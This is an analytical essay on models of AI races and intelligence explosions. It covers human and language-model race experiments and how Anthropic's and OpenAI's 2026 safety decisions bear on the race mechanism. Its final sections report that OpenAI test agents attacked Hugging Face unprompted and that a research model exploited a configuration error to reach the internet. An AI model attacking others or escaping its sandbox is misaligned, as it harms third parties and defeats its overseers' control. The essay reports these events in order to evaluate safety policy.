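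In the first of two tests of the law, Li and colleagues replaced its smooth progress with separate ideas that arrive at random times. The date of the explosion becomes uncertain, but an explosion still happens if and only if *r* > 1. This holds for any distribution of the ideas' sizes, as long as the sizes are independent and positive. They note that the result doesn't extend to setbacks or to returns that change over time.

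They then added a delay. Suppose an improvement contributes to research only after three months, because companies have to train and deploy a model first. During the first three months, research effort depends only on software that already existed at the start, so *A* grows by only a finite amount. Research in the next three months depends on software from the first three, so growth is again finite, and so on for every later period. With any fixed delay, however short, *A* therefore stays finite at all times, whatever the value of *r*. Growth is still extraordinarily fast. With *r* = 1.386 and a delay of three months, the number of digits in *A* eventually doubles about every 6.4 months. The proof assumes that no improvement feeds back into research instantly.

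In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) reaches the same conclusion for a wider class of models. His central quantity is the generation time, the time it takes to go once around the feedback loop from one AI system to its improved successor. If a quantity *A* starts at 1 and grows continuously at a rate of *A*², it becomes infinite after one unit of time. If instead each generation takes one unit of time and adds *A*² at the end, *A* grows from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442 over the first five generations, but it never becomes infinite.

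Ord shows that infinite growth requires two things. The generation times must shrink so fast that infinitely many of them fit into a finite period, and the improvements must add up without limit. Larger improvements can't make up for generation times that don't shrink fast enough. Ray Solomonoff's 1985 model meets both conditions. Computers double in speed after two years, and since they also do the research, each later doubling takes half as long as the one before. Infinitely many doublings therefore fit into four years. The shrinking doubling times in the AI 2027 forecast also add up to a finite time. But if no doubling can take less than a month, computers in Solomonoff's model are 64 times as fast after four years as they were at the start. From then on their speed doubles every month, so it grows exponentially but doesn't become infinite in a finite time.

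The power law also helps to produce the infinity. When growth is proportional to a power of *A*, anything faster than exponential reaches infinity in finite time, whereas growth proportional to *A* × log *A* is faster than exponential but always finite. Ord concludes that without strong assumptions about the formula, we can't tell from measurements over a limited period whether growth is heading for infinity. Monthly growth rates of 10%, 20% and 30% would be alarming, but they would be compatible with both kinds of growth.

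In Weisberg and Reisman's terms, the infinity is not robust, since it disappears when we represent progress in steps or add a delay. The condition *r* > 1 is more robust, because it still separates accelerating growth from slowing growth in the delayed model. For policy, the loss of the infinity may matter little. As Ord points out, if AI made research ten times faster without changing the shape of the curve, a decade of progress would happen every year. The length of the loop matters more. Chan and colleagues report that training runs can take three months or more, and that companies may be able to avoid some of this wait by repeatedly improving an existing model.

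### What 49% of the draws means

All of these models represent AI progress as a single number, *A*. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that this lets quantity substitute for quality. Under that assumption, enough first-year computer science students could replace Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli therefore separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, the amount of work AI does on those tasks with a given amount of computing power.

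In his model, progress keeps accelerating without more computing power or more human researchers only if both kinds of progress are fast enough. If only efficiency improves quickly, the tasks that still need humans hold everything up. If only capability improves quickly, a fixed amount of computing power has to cover more and more tasks. For each kind, he calculates a return that must exceed 1:

- Efficiency grows at about 0.92 a year and research staff at about 0.86 (both in natural logarithms), so the return is 0.92/0.86 = 1.07.
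- For capability, he combines the growth of AI's time horizon with the distribution of task lengths, and gets a return of 3.45. The distribution of long tasks rests on the 15 tasks in METR's collection that took people more than four hours. If he had counted tasks above one hour, the return would have been about 1.4.

Tadepalli then drew 200,000 random combinations of six inputs. The returns for capability and efficiency both exceeded 1 in 49% of the draws. Only the capability return exceeded 1 in 37%, only the efficiency return did in 7%, and neither did in 7%.

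The 49% is the share of 200,000 runs of one set of equations that produced an intelligence explosion, with inputs drawn from ranges that Tadepalli chose to cover the published estimates. He says explicitly that it isn't the probability of an explosion. Doctors who say that 49% of patients recover have counted patients, but nobody has observed 200,000 AI industries. The runs test parameter robustness, and on whether an explosion happens, the model fails that test about as clearly as possible, because the runs split almost evenly.

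The percentage also depends on choices that reasonable people could make differently. Efficiency is based on four published estimates, which range from 0.09 to 1.17 a year. Tadepalli gives half the weight to the highest, because it comes closest to measuring the quantity used in the model, and a sixth to each of the others. The table shows how the percentage changes with different weights and other choices. Figures marked "at most" are the share of draws in which efficiency alone is fast enough for an explosion, since an explosion also requires capability.

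| Choice | Share of draws with an explosion |
|---|---|
| Tadepalli's own choices | 49% |
| Equal weight for all four efficiency estimates | At most 42% |
| The lowest efficiency estimate left out | At most 70% |
| Only the lowest efficiency estimate | Practically none |
| AI's work can fully stand in for the tasks it can't do | 56% |
| A fixed delay, counting only infinite growth | None |

The fifth row concerns how easily research tasks can substitute for one another. Tadepalli assumes that they are complements, so more of one can't easily make up for a shortage of another. No direct estimate exists. The nearest evidence, by Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, concerns computing power and research staff. They find that the two are good substitutes if all research computing counts, but not substitutes at all if only experiments at the scale of the largest models count. Someone who accepted the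 first result without question would drop the capability condition.

Li and colleagues, whose model has no separate capability condition, find a 74% probability that *r* exceeds 1 under a distribution they selected. They warn that their calculation doesn't validate that distribution. Averaging the 74% and the 49% would make little sense, since the two figures are estimates of different things and are based partly on the same evidence.

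The more useful finding is that knowing the rate of efficiency progress exactly would remove 45% of the variation in whether an explosion happens, compared with 24% for the other five inputs together. Explosions happen in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. These figures too depend on the ranges the modeller chose, because an input given a narrow range can't cause much variation. But estimates of efficiency progress do differ more than tenfold, and researchers can use the result to decide what to measure next.

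Tadepalli also argues that a government wanting to prevent an explosion should slow efficiency progress first. Slowing it by about 6% would be enough at his central estimate, but the required slowdown rises to 60% at the upper end of his 95% interval, where the return on efficiency is 2.52. The model leaves out the computing power that companies need for experiments, which Tadepalli considers one of the biggest potential obstacles to an explosion. If experiments are the bottleneck, a government that slows efficiency progress might be restricting the wrong thing.

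## Testing the assumed behaviour on people and on language models

Comparing race models can't test the behavioural assumptions they share, but researchers can test them by putting people into a modelled race and watching what they do. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* reports such a test by Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han, who was also first author on the 2020 race model.

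### People in the nine-round race

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and 340 of them finished. Each person played one race against another participant, with both acting as companies in a "technological race". The instructions did not mention AI. The payoffs and the ending rule were the same as in the nine-round race worked through earlier, and the prize of 100 units was worth £2. After every round, both players saw the other's choice and who was ahead. The maximum risk of a setback was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game.

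Before the race, participants chose one of six gambles, ranging from a guaranteed 28 units to a coin toss for either 2 or 70. This choice measured their willingness to take risks.

In May 2024, Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered their hypotheses, recording them before they collected data. They expected people to be safer at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, and people's taste for risk to predict how often they were unsafe. The data supported neither hypothesis. From the second round on, participants were unsafe 55.8% of the time at 60% and 56.4% of the time at 90%, and their taste for risk, measured by the gambles they had chosen, did not predict how often they were unsafe.

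The first of these results counts against the race models. In the two-strategy calculation with copying, developers switch from unsafe to safe at a risk of about 66%, which lies between the risks in the two versions. A model with four strategies and strong copying, which Pham and colleagues reconstructed, predicts 98% unsafe play at a risk of 60% and 2% at a risk of 90%. But given how much participants varied, the data are hard to reconcile with a fall in unsafe play of more than about six percentage points, or eight if the two members of each pair tended to behave alike.

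A fair defence of the models is that copying takes time. The participants played only once and never saw how other pairs had fared, so they had nobody to copy except their rival. The experiment therefore did not test the copying rule. To test it, an experimenter could have people play many races and show them other players' earnings between races.

Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10% version later, after noticing that participants were not behaving as the original model predicted. Participants in this version acted unsafely 64.0% of the time. In simple comparisons, this rate is significantly higher than the rates at 60% and 90%, although one figure caption in the paper reverses the direction. However, the three versions ran at different times between June 2024 and July 2025, so participants were not randomly assigned to a risk level. South Africans made up 69% of the players at 10%,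 23% at 60% and 43% at 90%. The simple comparisons also treat the two members of a pair as independent, although they were reacting to each other. Regressions that adjust for nationality and account for the pairing show no significant difference between the three versions.

### What the players reacted to

After finding no support for either hypothesis, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for factors that did predict unsafe choices. They labelled this analysis exploratory because they chose what to examine after seeing the data. They used logistic regression on 2,888 decisions by 338 participants in 172 pairs. In this method, each factor adds to or subtracts from the logarithm of the odds of an unsafe choice.

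The rival's last move mattered most. In the fullest regression, an unsafe choice by the rival adds 0.607 to the log-odds that the player is unsafe (p = 0.002). For a player who was safe in the previous round, this raises a 50% probability of being unsafe to 65%. For a player who was unsafe, the two relevant coefficients add up to 1.007, which would raise 50% to 73%.

The paper's title refers to another finding, that players who are ahead in the race are more careful than players who are behind. Each step of lead over the rival has a coefficient of −0.296, which is barely significant at the usual 0.05 level (p = 0.048). If the regression leaves out what the player did in the first round, the coefficient shrinks to −0.238 and is no longer significant (p = 0.113).

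The coefficient of −0.296 also applies only after a round in which both players chose safely. The regression includes an interaction of +0.466 between position and the player's own last choice, and smaller interactions involving the rival's choice. The effect of a one-step lead in each situation is −0.296 plus the interactions that apply there.

| Previous round | Effect of a one-step lead | A 50% chance of being unsafe becomes |
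|---|---|---|
| Both safe | −0.296 | 43% |
| Player safe, rival unsafe | −0.078 | 48% |
| Player unsafe, rival safe | +0.170 | 54% |
| Both unsafe | +0.205 | 55% |

The estimated effect does reverse after a player's own unsafe choice. Participants were unsafe in 58% of their decisions, so the two lower rows cover more of the race than the two upper rows. A simpler regression with a single position effect for all situations gives +0.065, or +0.106 without the first-round choice. Neither figure is significant at the usual level, but on average the players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly less careful. The paper reports no margin of error for the sums in the table, so the two positive values could easily be zero.

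People may still take more risks when they are behind. Unsafe work is faster, so careless people tend to get ahead and then stay careless, which would hide some of the effect of falling behind. Controlling for the first-round choice partly corrects for this and moves the coefficient in the direction the title suggests. The title's claim may be right, but these numbers are not enough to establish it.

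The preregistered regression, which gives each pair its own baseline, weakens both findings. The coefficient is 0.282 (p = 0.057) for the rival's unsafe choice and −0.286 (p = 0.064) for each step of lead. Pham and colleagues reran the fullest exploratory regression on the public data and matched its main coefficients to within 0.002. This is a useful check, but it uses the same 338 people, and both experimenters were among the study's authors.

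### What the experiment warrants

The best-supported conclusion is that the players reacted to each other. The experimenters matched strangers at random, so the two players' choices should be unrelated unless they react to each other or something affects them both. The passage of time could affect both, and the regressions do not include it. If everybody became less careful as the race went on, a rival's unsafe choice would predict a player's next unsafe choice even if neither paid attention to the other. Fernández Domingos and Han accept that their coefficients describe associations and do not isolate causes. An experimenter could isolate the effect of a rival's choices by pairing some participants with a computer that chose between safe and unsafe at random.

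Fernández Domingos and Han advise reducing competitive pressure, but they never varied that pressure in their experiment. They acknowledge as a limitation that every participant had one rival and could win the same prize. The experiment needed some participants who raced alone. Under the same rules, a lone developer facing a 60% risk can expect 127 units from always being safe and only 54 from always being unsafe. If lone players were still unsafe more than half the time, rivalry could hardly be the main reason for their unsafe choices, and we might suspect the larger payoffs in each round or boredom. If they were nearly always safe, the claim that competition causes unsafe development would have its first direct support from human behaviour in this game.

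Fernández Domingos and Han also present an evolutionary model that reproduces the pattern of results. Its four strategies are always safe, always unsafe and the two conditional ones from the nine-round race. They chose these strategies based on the regression results, then fitted the strength of copying and the rate of random strategy changes to the data. The best fit has weak copying and frequent random changes.

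This fit is weak evidence for the model. The set of four strategies stays the same if "safe" and "unsafe" are swapped, so participants who ignored the risk and picked a strategy at random would average exactly 50% unsafe in every version. The observed averages were 64%, 56% and 56%. A model with enough randomness will therefore come fairly close whether or not its account of the payoffs is right. A severe test would be to publish the model's prediction for a risk of 30%, with the settings fixed, before recruiting people to play that version.

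### From paid participants to companies

Even if better experiments confirmed the reaction to rivals, we would still have to ask about external validity, the extent to which a finding holds outside the setting that produced it. The participants were 28 years old on average and spent about 20 minutes on the study for a bonus of at most £5. At an AI company, a decision to shorten testing passes through many people, including some whose job is to object to it.

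These differences could have opposite effects, so we can't assume that the experiment gives a cautious estimate. A company has analysts who could work out that a 90% risk of losing everything is a bad bet, so it might respond to risk far more than the participants did. But its managers have careers and shares that depend on beating a particular rival, so they might respond more strongly to that rival as well.

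The largest difference between the experiment and a race between companies is probably what the players can see. Participants learned after each round whether their rival had been safe. Companies see their rivals' product launches but seldom see which tests were skipped. If companies react to a rival's speed instead of its carelessness, a careful but fast rival could provoke the same response as a careless one.

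Earlier experiments on contests give some reason to expect the effect of falling behind to appear in other settings. The paper cites several in which people took more risks when their chance of winning was low, though the size of the effect depended on the rules and the contestants. A race experiment with product managers who decide in groups would be more persuasive than another with individuals from Prolific.

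The negative results carry over somewhat better. The 136 participants who faced a 90% risk are a counterexample to the claim that anyone who faces these payoffs will become careful when the risk is high enough. A modeller who still assumes this of AI companies has to explain why the companies would differ from the participants.

### Language models in the same race

Experiments on managers are slow and expensive, so it is tempting to use language models in their place. Instead of writing a rule for every agent, a modeller can describe a company and its situation in ordinary words and ask the language model for a decision. Because the language model has learned from an enormous amount of human writing, it may decide as people would.

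Pham and colleagues tried this with the same race and set up a four-level audit. They first checked that the program applied the rules correctly. Then they tested whether a language model could follow the game, and whether its choices stayed the same when they described the game differently. They proposed comparing its behaviour with people's only after these checks.

For the second level, they wrote 41 test questions about the game and ran variations of them on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, collecting 685 answers.

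| What the question asked for | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| The payoff for one round | 100% |
| A rule of the game | 97.4% |
| The final result of a race | 53.3% |
| The current state of the race | 37.0% |
| The state after one more round | 22.2% |
| An expected payoff | 16.7% |
| All questions together | 59.1% |

The model could not keep score, even though it could recite the rules. A modeller who only checked that its answers about the rules made sense would have missed the failure.

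Pham and colleagues did not put these questions to the seven newer models they compared with people. Those models may well do much better, but by the study's own standard we should know their scores before describing their choices as strategies.

The seven models differed widely. Over the first five rounds, GPT-5-nano was unsafe 17% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22%, Claude Opus 5 33% and GPT-5.4-nano 54%. The three Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%. People were unsafe 56% of the time. A researcher using one of these models to estimate how common unsafe development is could therefore get an answer as low as 17% or as high as 83%, depending on the model.

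GPT-5.4-nano's average is the closest to the human one, and it also resembled people in its response to risk, with rates of 58%, 50% and 57% in the three versions. However, Pham and colleagues also measured which facts about the race best predicted each player's next choice. The rival's last move accounted for 48% of the predictive weight for people and 7% for GPT-5.4-nano, though these shares are rough because the predictions were barely better than guessing in both cases. Suppose a regulator wanted to know what would happen if developers could no longer see each other's choices. People might change their behaviour a great deal, because they react to their rivals, while GPT-5.4-nano would probably carry on as before. This is another case of equifinality, which matching the average does not rule out.

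Claude Opus 5 chose the unsafe option nearly every time at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest. A player who calculated expected payoffs might well do the same, but the human participants did not. Language models are trained on a great deal of game theory, so when one behaves as the theory predicts, it may be reproducing its training material. Its behaviour would then be little evidence of whether people or companies follow the theory.

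Pham and colleagues conclude that humans are more diverse. Their software sorted the races into eleven patterns of play, and human participants appeared in all of them, while every race by Claude Opus 5 fell into two. But they compared 340 different people with 60 results from one model playing against itself, and 60 results from one person might look repetitive too. A fairer comparison would mix several models in one population, although the modeller would then have to choose the mixture.

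### The same game in different words

The third level of the audit tests whether the wording of the game affects play. Pham and colleagues presented the same game to Qwen2.5-7B as eight different stories, with the letters P and Q in place of the words "safe" and "unsafe". The rate of unsafe play differed from the rate in a plain, abstract version by up to 34.0 percentage points. Some of this difference built up during the race, as one changed choice led to others. When they asked for a single decision at a fixed point in the race, the largest difference was 16.7 points.

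In the story about technology, the model never acted unsafely at any level of risk. In other stories it acted unsafely up to about a third of the time. The letters used to label the options also seemed to matter, since six of the stories changed the model's behaviour when P stood for "safe" and none did when Q stood for "safe".

In another test, the model received a card listing the consequences of each choice, all of which a competent player could have calculated. The share of its choices that were unsafe rose from 52.0% to 60.8%, although the margins of error overlap.

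Pham and colleagues interpret the test with stories and letters cautiously. In that version, the model correctly answered only 12.5% of the questions about updating the state of the race, so it was hardly playing the game. They also changed the letters in step with the repetitions, which makes the effect of the letters hard to separate from other differences between runs.

Newer models can be just as sensitive. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2 play a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma. They told it to be strategic and maximise its payoff, and varied only whether this instruction was laid out as a paragraph, a list or a table. This changed the rate of cooperation by up to 76 percentage points, while the same change of layout moved another model's rate by only one point. People react to wording too,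 so some sensitivity could be realistic, but a company would be unlikely to change its safety policy because of the layout of a memo.

Ye and colleagues conclude that a claim should be no stronger than its robustness tests support. Someone who uses a simulation to generate hypotheses needs to show that the result doesn't depend on one prompt or one model. Someone who claims to have found a mechanism should also vary the agents' memory and how they interact, and policy advice requires the most testing. This is sensible, but a result could hold under every change of wording and still be false of AI companies.

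Personas raise a further problem because a modeller who describes the executives in a prompt largely decides how they will behave. Pham and colleagues gave some models a sentence describing the company's executive as more or less willing to take risks. Unsafe play was between 50.5 and 98.3 percentage points higher with the boldest description than with the most cautious, depending on the model. Among the human participants, measured taste for risk had almost no relation to unsafe play (a correlation of −0.015). The description therefore acts as a behavioural rule of the kind language models were supposed to replace, and it is harder to inspect than an explicit rule.

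### The dispute over simulated actors

Critics of agent-based models have long complained that the agents are too simple and that modellers rarely check them against data. *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) reviews simulations that use language models as agents and finds that they address the first complaint but worsen the second. Many studies relied only on someone's judgement that the agents were "believable". Even the most rigorous studies did not adequately show that the output was accurate enough for the model's purpose.

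Larooij and Törnberg give several reasons why language models may make validation harder. Nobody can trace why a model gave a particular answer. Models often portray social groups as stereotypes. Their training data may contain the very events that a simulation is supposed to produce. Models also make things up, so an agent may describe a past event that never happened to it.

The concern about training data applies especially to AI races, because the text that language models learn from probably includes years of articles warning that competition will make AI developers careless. A model that cuts corners when asked to play an AI company may be reproducing the behaviour those articles describe. Pham and colleagues partly checked for this by changing the story, and Qwen2.5-7B never played unsafely in the story about technology. A fuller check would use frontier models and compare an AI story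 with an unfamiliar one that has the same payoffs.

Li and Tao (2026), in *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation*, argue that better agents would still not be enough. Their argument can be put like this:

1. What people do depends on what they can see, when they can act and what their institutions reward, as well as on what they are like.
2. Most simulations with language models leave these things vague or bury them in the prompt.
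3. So even perfectly human agents could produce the wrong collective outcome.

The race game illustrates (1). The modeller decides, as part of the game, whether players can see each other's safety choices, and no improvement in the players would reveal a mistake in that rule.

Li and Tao respond to the objection that spelling out the environment brings back the rigid rules that language models were meant to replace. They argue that leaving the rules out just moves the assumptions into the prompt and the order agents take turns in. The effect of the personas supports their argument.

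The best way to defend such simulations is to accept most of these points and rely on comparisons. Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, had four language models play a game in which each side can attack or do nothing, and the first attack ends the game. He ran 320 games and changed one feature at a time. In the basic version with two players, 65% of games ended in an attack. This rose to 81.3% with three players and fell to 42.5% when the players could send each other messages. When they knew that the game would last exactly ten rounds, every game ended in an attack. The four models differed greatly in how aggressive they were, but each change moved the attack rate in the same direction for all of them.

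This design is much better than looking at one average, because a bias that affects every version equally drops out of the comparison. It also varies the number of rivals, which the race experiment with people did not. But part of the effect of adding a rival is arithmetic, because a game ends as soon as anybody attacks and three players provide more opportunities than two. If each player independently attacked with a probability of 41%, 65% of two-player games and 79% of three-player games would end in an attack, without anyone becoming more aggressive. The real players were not all alike, since about half of the attacks in the basic version came from both sides at once. Allowing for that, arithmetic could still account for up to about 11 of the 16 points.

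Chupilkin did not test other wordings, and he argues that identical results under every possible prompt would not be a meaningful standard. He is right about the exact percentages, but given what Ye and colleagues found, we want to know whether at least the direction of each effect stays the same when the layout changes. He does not claim that his results apply to real states, and he recommends the method for testing theoretical intuitions and generating hypotheses.

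Comparisons with people suggest that even this modest use needs care in longer games. In *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026) gave six models the same crisis exercises that groups of students had worked through. The models picked the same action as the students between 25% and 54% of the time in the first round, and between 16% and 33% in the second. The students had three to six options for each decision, so random choices would have matched theirs between 17% and 33% of the time. However, only one group of students played each country or organisation, so we don't know how often a second group would have agreed with the first. If the models do diverge from people after a single round, matching people's behaviour over a nine-round race would be difficult.

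### Companies played by their own models

*AGI Multi-Agent Alignment Simulation* (DavidGhiberdic and Zoe L, May 2026) takes the idea of simulated actors further by having Claude play Anthropic, GPT play OpenAI, Gemini play Google DeepMind and DeepSeek's model play DeepSeek. Each turn represents a year, in which a company can take up to two actions, such as buying computing power, lobbying its government or weakening a competitor. Panels of three language models check the proposed actions and score the companies' conduct.

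DavidGhiberdic and Zoe L ran dozens of three-year simulations and describe the work as a proof of concept. They report that Claude consistently improved its position the most, and that general prosperity scores were higher in runs where the companies could exchange messages. They also report that the results depended heavily on the scoring. The players bought computing power and invested when resources counted for more, but held back and communicated more honestly when good conduct did.

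The simulation can't yet show whether competition makes companies careless, because none of the seven available actions involves testing a system or skipping a test. The scoring is also a problem, because every panel of judges includes copies of three of the four players (Claude, GPT and Gemini) but not of the fourth, DeepSeek.

A larger problem is that Claude may not be a good stand-in for Anthropic. Anthropic's employees trained Claude to be a useful assistant, not to reproduce the decisions of Anthropic's managers. A simple check would be to have Claude play OpenAI and GPT play Anthropic. If each model kept its behaviour in the new role, the simulation would be evidence about the models, which could be useful if companies ever let such models make competitive decisions. If the behaviour stayed with the role, it would reflect the models' training data about each company, or the starting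 resources and values that the designers gave that company.

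## Checking the mechanism against what AI laboratories have done

Anthropic published rules in February 2026 for how it will respond to its rivals, so we can compare a simulated Anthropic with the real company. In the same year OpenAI twice stopped some of its training. A handful of decisions by two companies is too few for statistics. Historians and political scientists who study single wars or revolutions have the same difficulty, and one of their methods is process tracing. The researcher works out what traces a proposed mechanism should leave in one case, such as letters, orders or a certain sequence of events, and then looks for them.

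Suppose someone claims that a company shortened its safety tests because a rival was about to launch a product. For that to be true, the managers must have known about the launch before they shortened the tests. If the records show that they learned of it a week afterward, the explanation is almost certainly wrong. Political scientists call this a hoop test because an explanation must get through the hoop to remain under consideration. Passing the test is only weak evidence for the explanation, since managers follow rivals' launches anyway.

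A smoking-gun test, by contrast, is a search for evidence that would strongly support the explanation if found, such as a message from the chief executive telling staff to skip a test so that the company can launch first. Failing to find one would prove little, because people seldom write such messages and companies seldom publish them.

Bayes' rule, which tells us how much a piece of evidence should change a belief, makes the difference precise. As an invented illustration, suppose we give the explanation a probability of 0.5. We expect a certain trace with probability 0.8 if the explanation is true and 0.4 if it is false. If we find the trace, the probability becomes

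(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.67.

The table repeats this calculation for a hoop test and a smoking-gun test, again with invented numbers and a starting probability of 0.5.

| Kind of trace | Chance of the trace if the explanation is true | Chance if it is false | Belief if we find it | Belief if we don't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.67 | 0.25 |
| Hoop test | 0.95 | 0.6 | 0.61 | 0.11 |
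| Smoking gun | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.91 | 0.42 |

### What the race mechanism predicts

If competition makes AI developers careless in the way the race models describe, we should expect at least three things of real laboratories:

- They drop precautions and give their rivals as the reason.
- They keep precautions, or add new ones, when their rivals match them.
- Those that are behind take more risks than those that are ahead.

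Nearly every race model implies that having rivals makes developers drop precautions. A company could do this without admitting why, so an open admission is closer to a smoking-gun test than to a hoop test: finding one would strongly support the mechanism, but not finding one would count little against it. The prediction about matching comes from models with conditional strategies. The prediction about laggards comes from the experiment on people, where the evidence for it was shaky, and from Armstrong and colleagues' version with public capabilities, in which the leading team is exactly as careful as its lead allows.

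A laboratory that slows down when its rivals do not counts against the simplest model. In that model, a nine-round race with two strategies, being safe against a careless rival is the better strategy only if the risk of losing everything is above 92%.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Since 2023 Anthropic has had a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Earlier versions committed the company to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) makes the commitments to delay depend on competitors. The first two of these commitments apply to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams.

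| Situation | Does Anthropic promise to delay? |
|---|---|
| Anthropic clearly leads | Yes, until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| All competitors at the frontier can make such an argument | Yes, until its own protections match theirs |
| One competitor has a better safeguard at a similar cost | Not necessarily, but it will make a significant effort to match it |
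| Anthropic is level with, or behind, less careful competitors | No |

Anthropic cites its rivals as a reason, arguing that if one developer paused while others continued with weak safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". In its view, the more careful companies could then no longer carry out useful work on safety. This is about the strongest evidence for the mechanism that we could hope to find in a public document.

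However, Anthropic relaxed only a promise about the future. It writes that the situation it fears has not yet arisen. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, confirm that the company lowered none of its existing safeguards.

Anthropic's old policy also depended on what rivals did. Williams and Freund point out that the original version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency" caused by a reckless competitor. The second version widened this exception to cover any competitor about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic therefore used to start from strong safeguards and could weaken them if others did not follow, whereas it now starts from weaker safeguards and strengthens them if others do, or if it has a clear lead. In the race models, this would be a move from the conditional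 strategy that starts safe to the one that starts unsafe. The real change is smaller, because Anthropic still promises to maintain its current protections against the misuse of its models for chemical and biological weapons, whatever its rivals do.

Anthropic (2026) lists three other reasons in its announcement of the new policy: it often could not tell whether a model had passed a threshold, the political climate had turned against regulation, and a single company could hardly meet the strictest requirements. The research organisation RAND describes its highest standard for protecting models from theft as "currently not possible". None of the three is a fear of losing ground to a competitor. Williams and Freund mention another reason. Crossing a threshold triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that it had crossed one.

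The clause about a significant lead helps to separate these explanations. If the safeguards were impossible, Anthropic would have no reason to promise to wait for them only when it is ahead. Vague thresholds don't explain the condition either, because they are equally vague whoever leads. The clause is therefore much more likely if rivalry shaped the policy, though the other reasons may well explain other parts of the rewrite.

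It is less clear which kind of rivalry is involved. In most of the race models, developers cut corners to win a prize. Anthropic instead describes a fear that someone less careful will win, which resembles the "enmity" in Armstrong and colleagues' model. But a company that cared only about the prize could write the same paragraph. We would learn more if Anthropic had to choose between hurrying and losing to a rival it considered just as careful as itself. On paper, it has promised to delay in that case if its own protections fall short of the rival's. The blogger Zvi is therefore a little too harsh when he writes, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, that Anthropic commits to safety only when it leads.

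Anthropic clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, adds that the company would "strongly consider" pausing even in cases the commitments do not cover. This may well be sincere, but it makes the policy less useful for testing the mechanism, because if Anthropic is level with a careless rival, both pausing and continuing would be consistent with the policy.

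### OpenAI's pauses

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked, without instructions, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 7 August, OpenAI announced that its upcoming model Astra might have reached "Critical" cyber capability, the level at which OpenAI's safety framework requires safeguards even during development. OpenAI added that Astra had played no part in the attack.

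Eleven days later, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused some training for two weeks. The pause covered reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, on the latest models intended for release. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. The company reported "great cost and delays", and estimated that monitoring its models was adding roughly 20% to the computing power used by the monitored work.

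OpenAI does not mention competitors in that post, as either a reason to slow down or a reason not to. A costly pause without any condition about rivals is hard to square with the simplest race model, and several other explanations fit it better:

- **The security incident.** OpenAI writes that it restricted its models in research clusters immediately after the attack, then let each kind of work resume as it met the new controls.
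- **Its own earlier policy.** OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from 2025, requires safeguards during the development of a Critical model, whatever the plans for its release. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) gives this as the reason for slowing work on Astra.
- **Regulation and liability.** California, New York and the European Union have begun to require frameworks of this kind, so a company that ignored its own would invite awkward questions. Organisations that its agents had attacked might also have had legal claims.
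- **Reputation and technical trouble.** Customers are unlikely to trust agents that attack other companies, and a company has commercial reasons to repair a product that doesn't work as intended.

The timing separates the first two explanations. OpenAI imposed its first restrictions before it judged that Astra might be Critical, so the rule for Critical models cannot explain them. The rule probably explains some of the later measures, but OpenAI's leaders still had a choice, because the framework lets them reject recommendations from the internal group that oversees it. Fear of lawsuits is harder to separate from fear of harm, because the same controls reduce both risks. The legal advice OpenAI's board received might settle the question, but it is not public.

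The second pause was similar. In September a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models. Training resumed on 1 October, after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, describes how the company moved research into offline environments and had its strongest models attack the barriers.

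The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had patched the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the patches.

Competitive pressure could explain why both pauses were short, but a company without rivals would also resume work once it had finished its repairs. A plan that set the resumption date in advance and justified it by a competitor's schedule would be very strong evidence for the race mechanism, though nobody outside OpenAI seems to have seen such a plan.

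A laboratory might also withhold a finished model that had done badly in its safety tests. It would be almost impossible to tell whether caution or technical trouble was the reason, since few customers would want an unreliable model. Withholding a release also reduces a laboratory's income more than it slows its research. Elon Musk expected companies to be able to withhold new capabilities from the public while research carried on, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. In a race model, a developer that did this would lose some of the benefit it earns each round but none of its progress towards the prize, so a withheld release is weaker evidence against the mechanism than a pause in training.

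### Matching a rival's commitment

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that AI companies should slow the growth of their models' capabilities so that safety work can keep up. He writes that a race to the bottom, "spurred by commercial incentives", can worsen the risks of AI.

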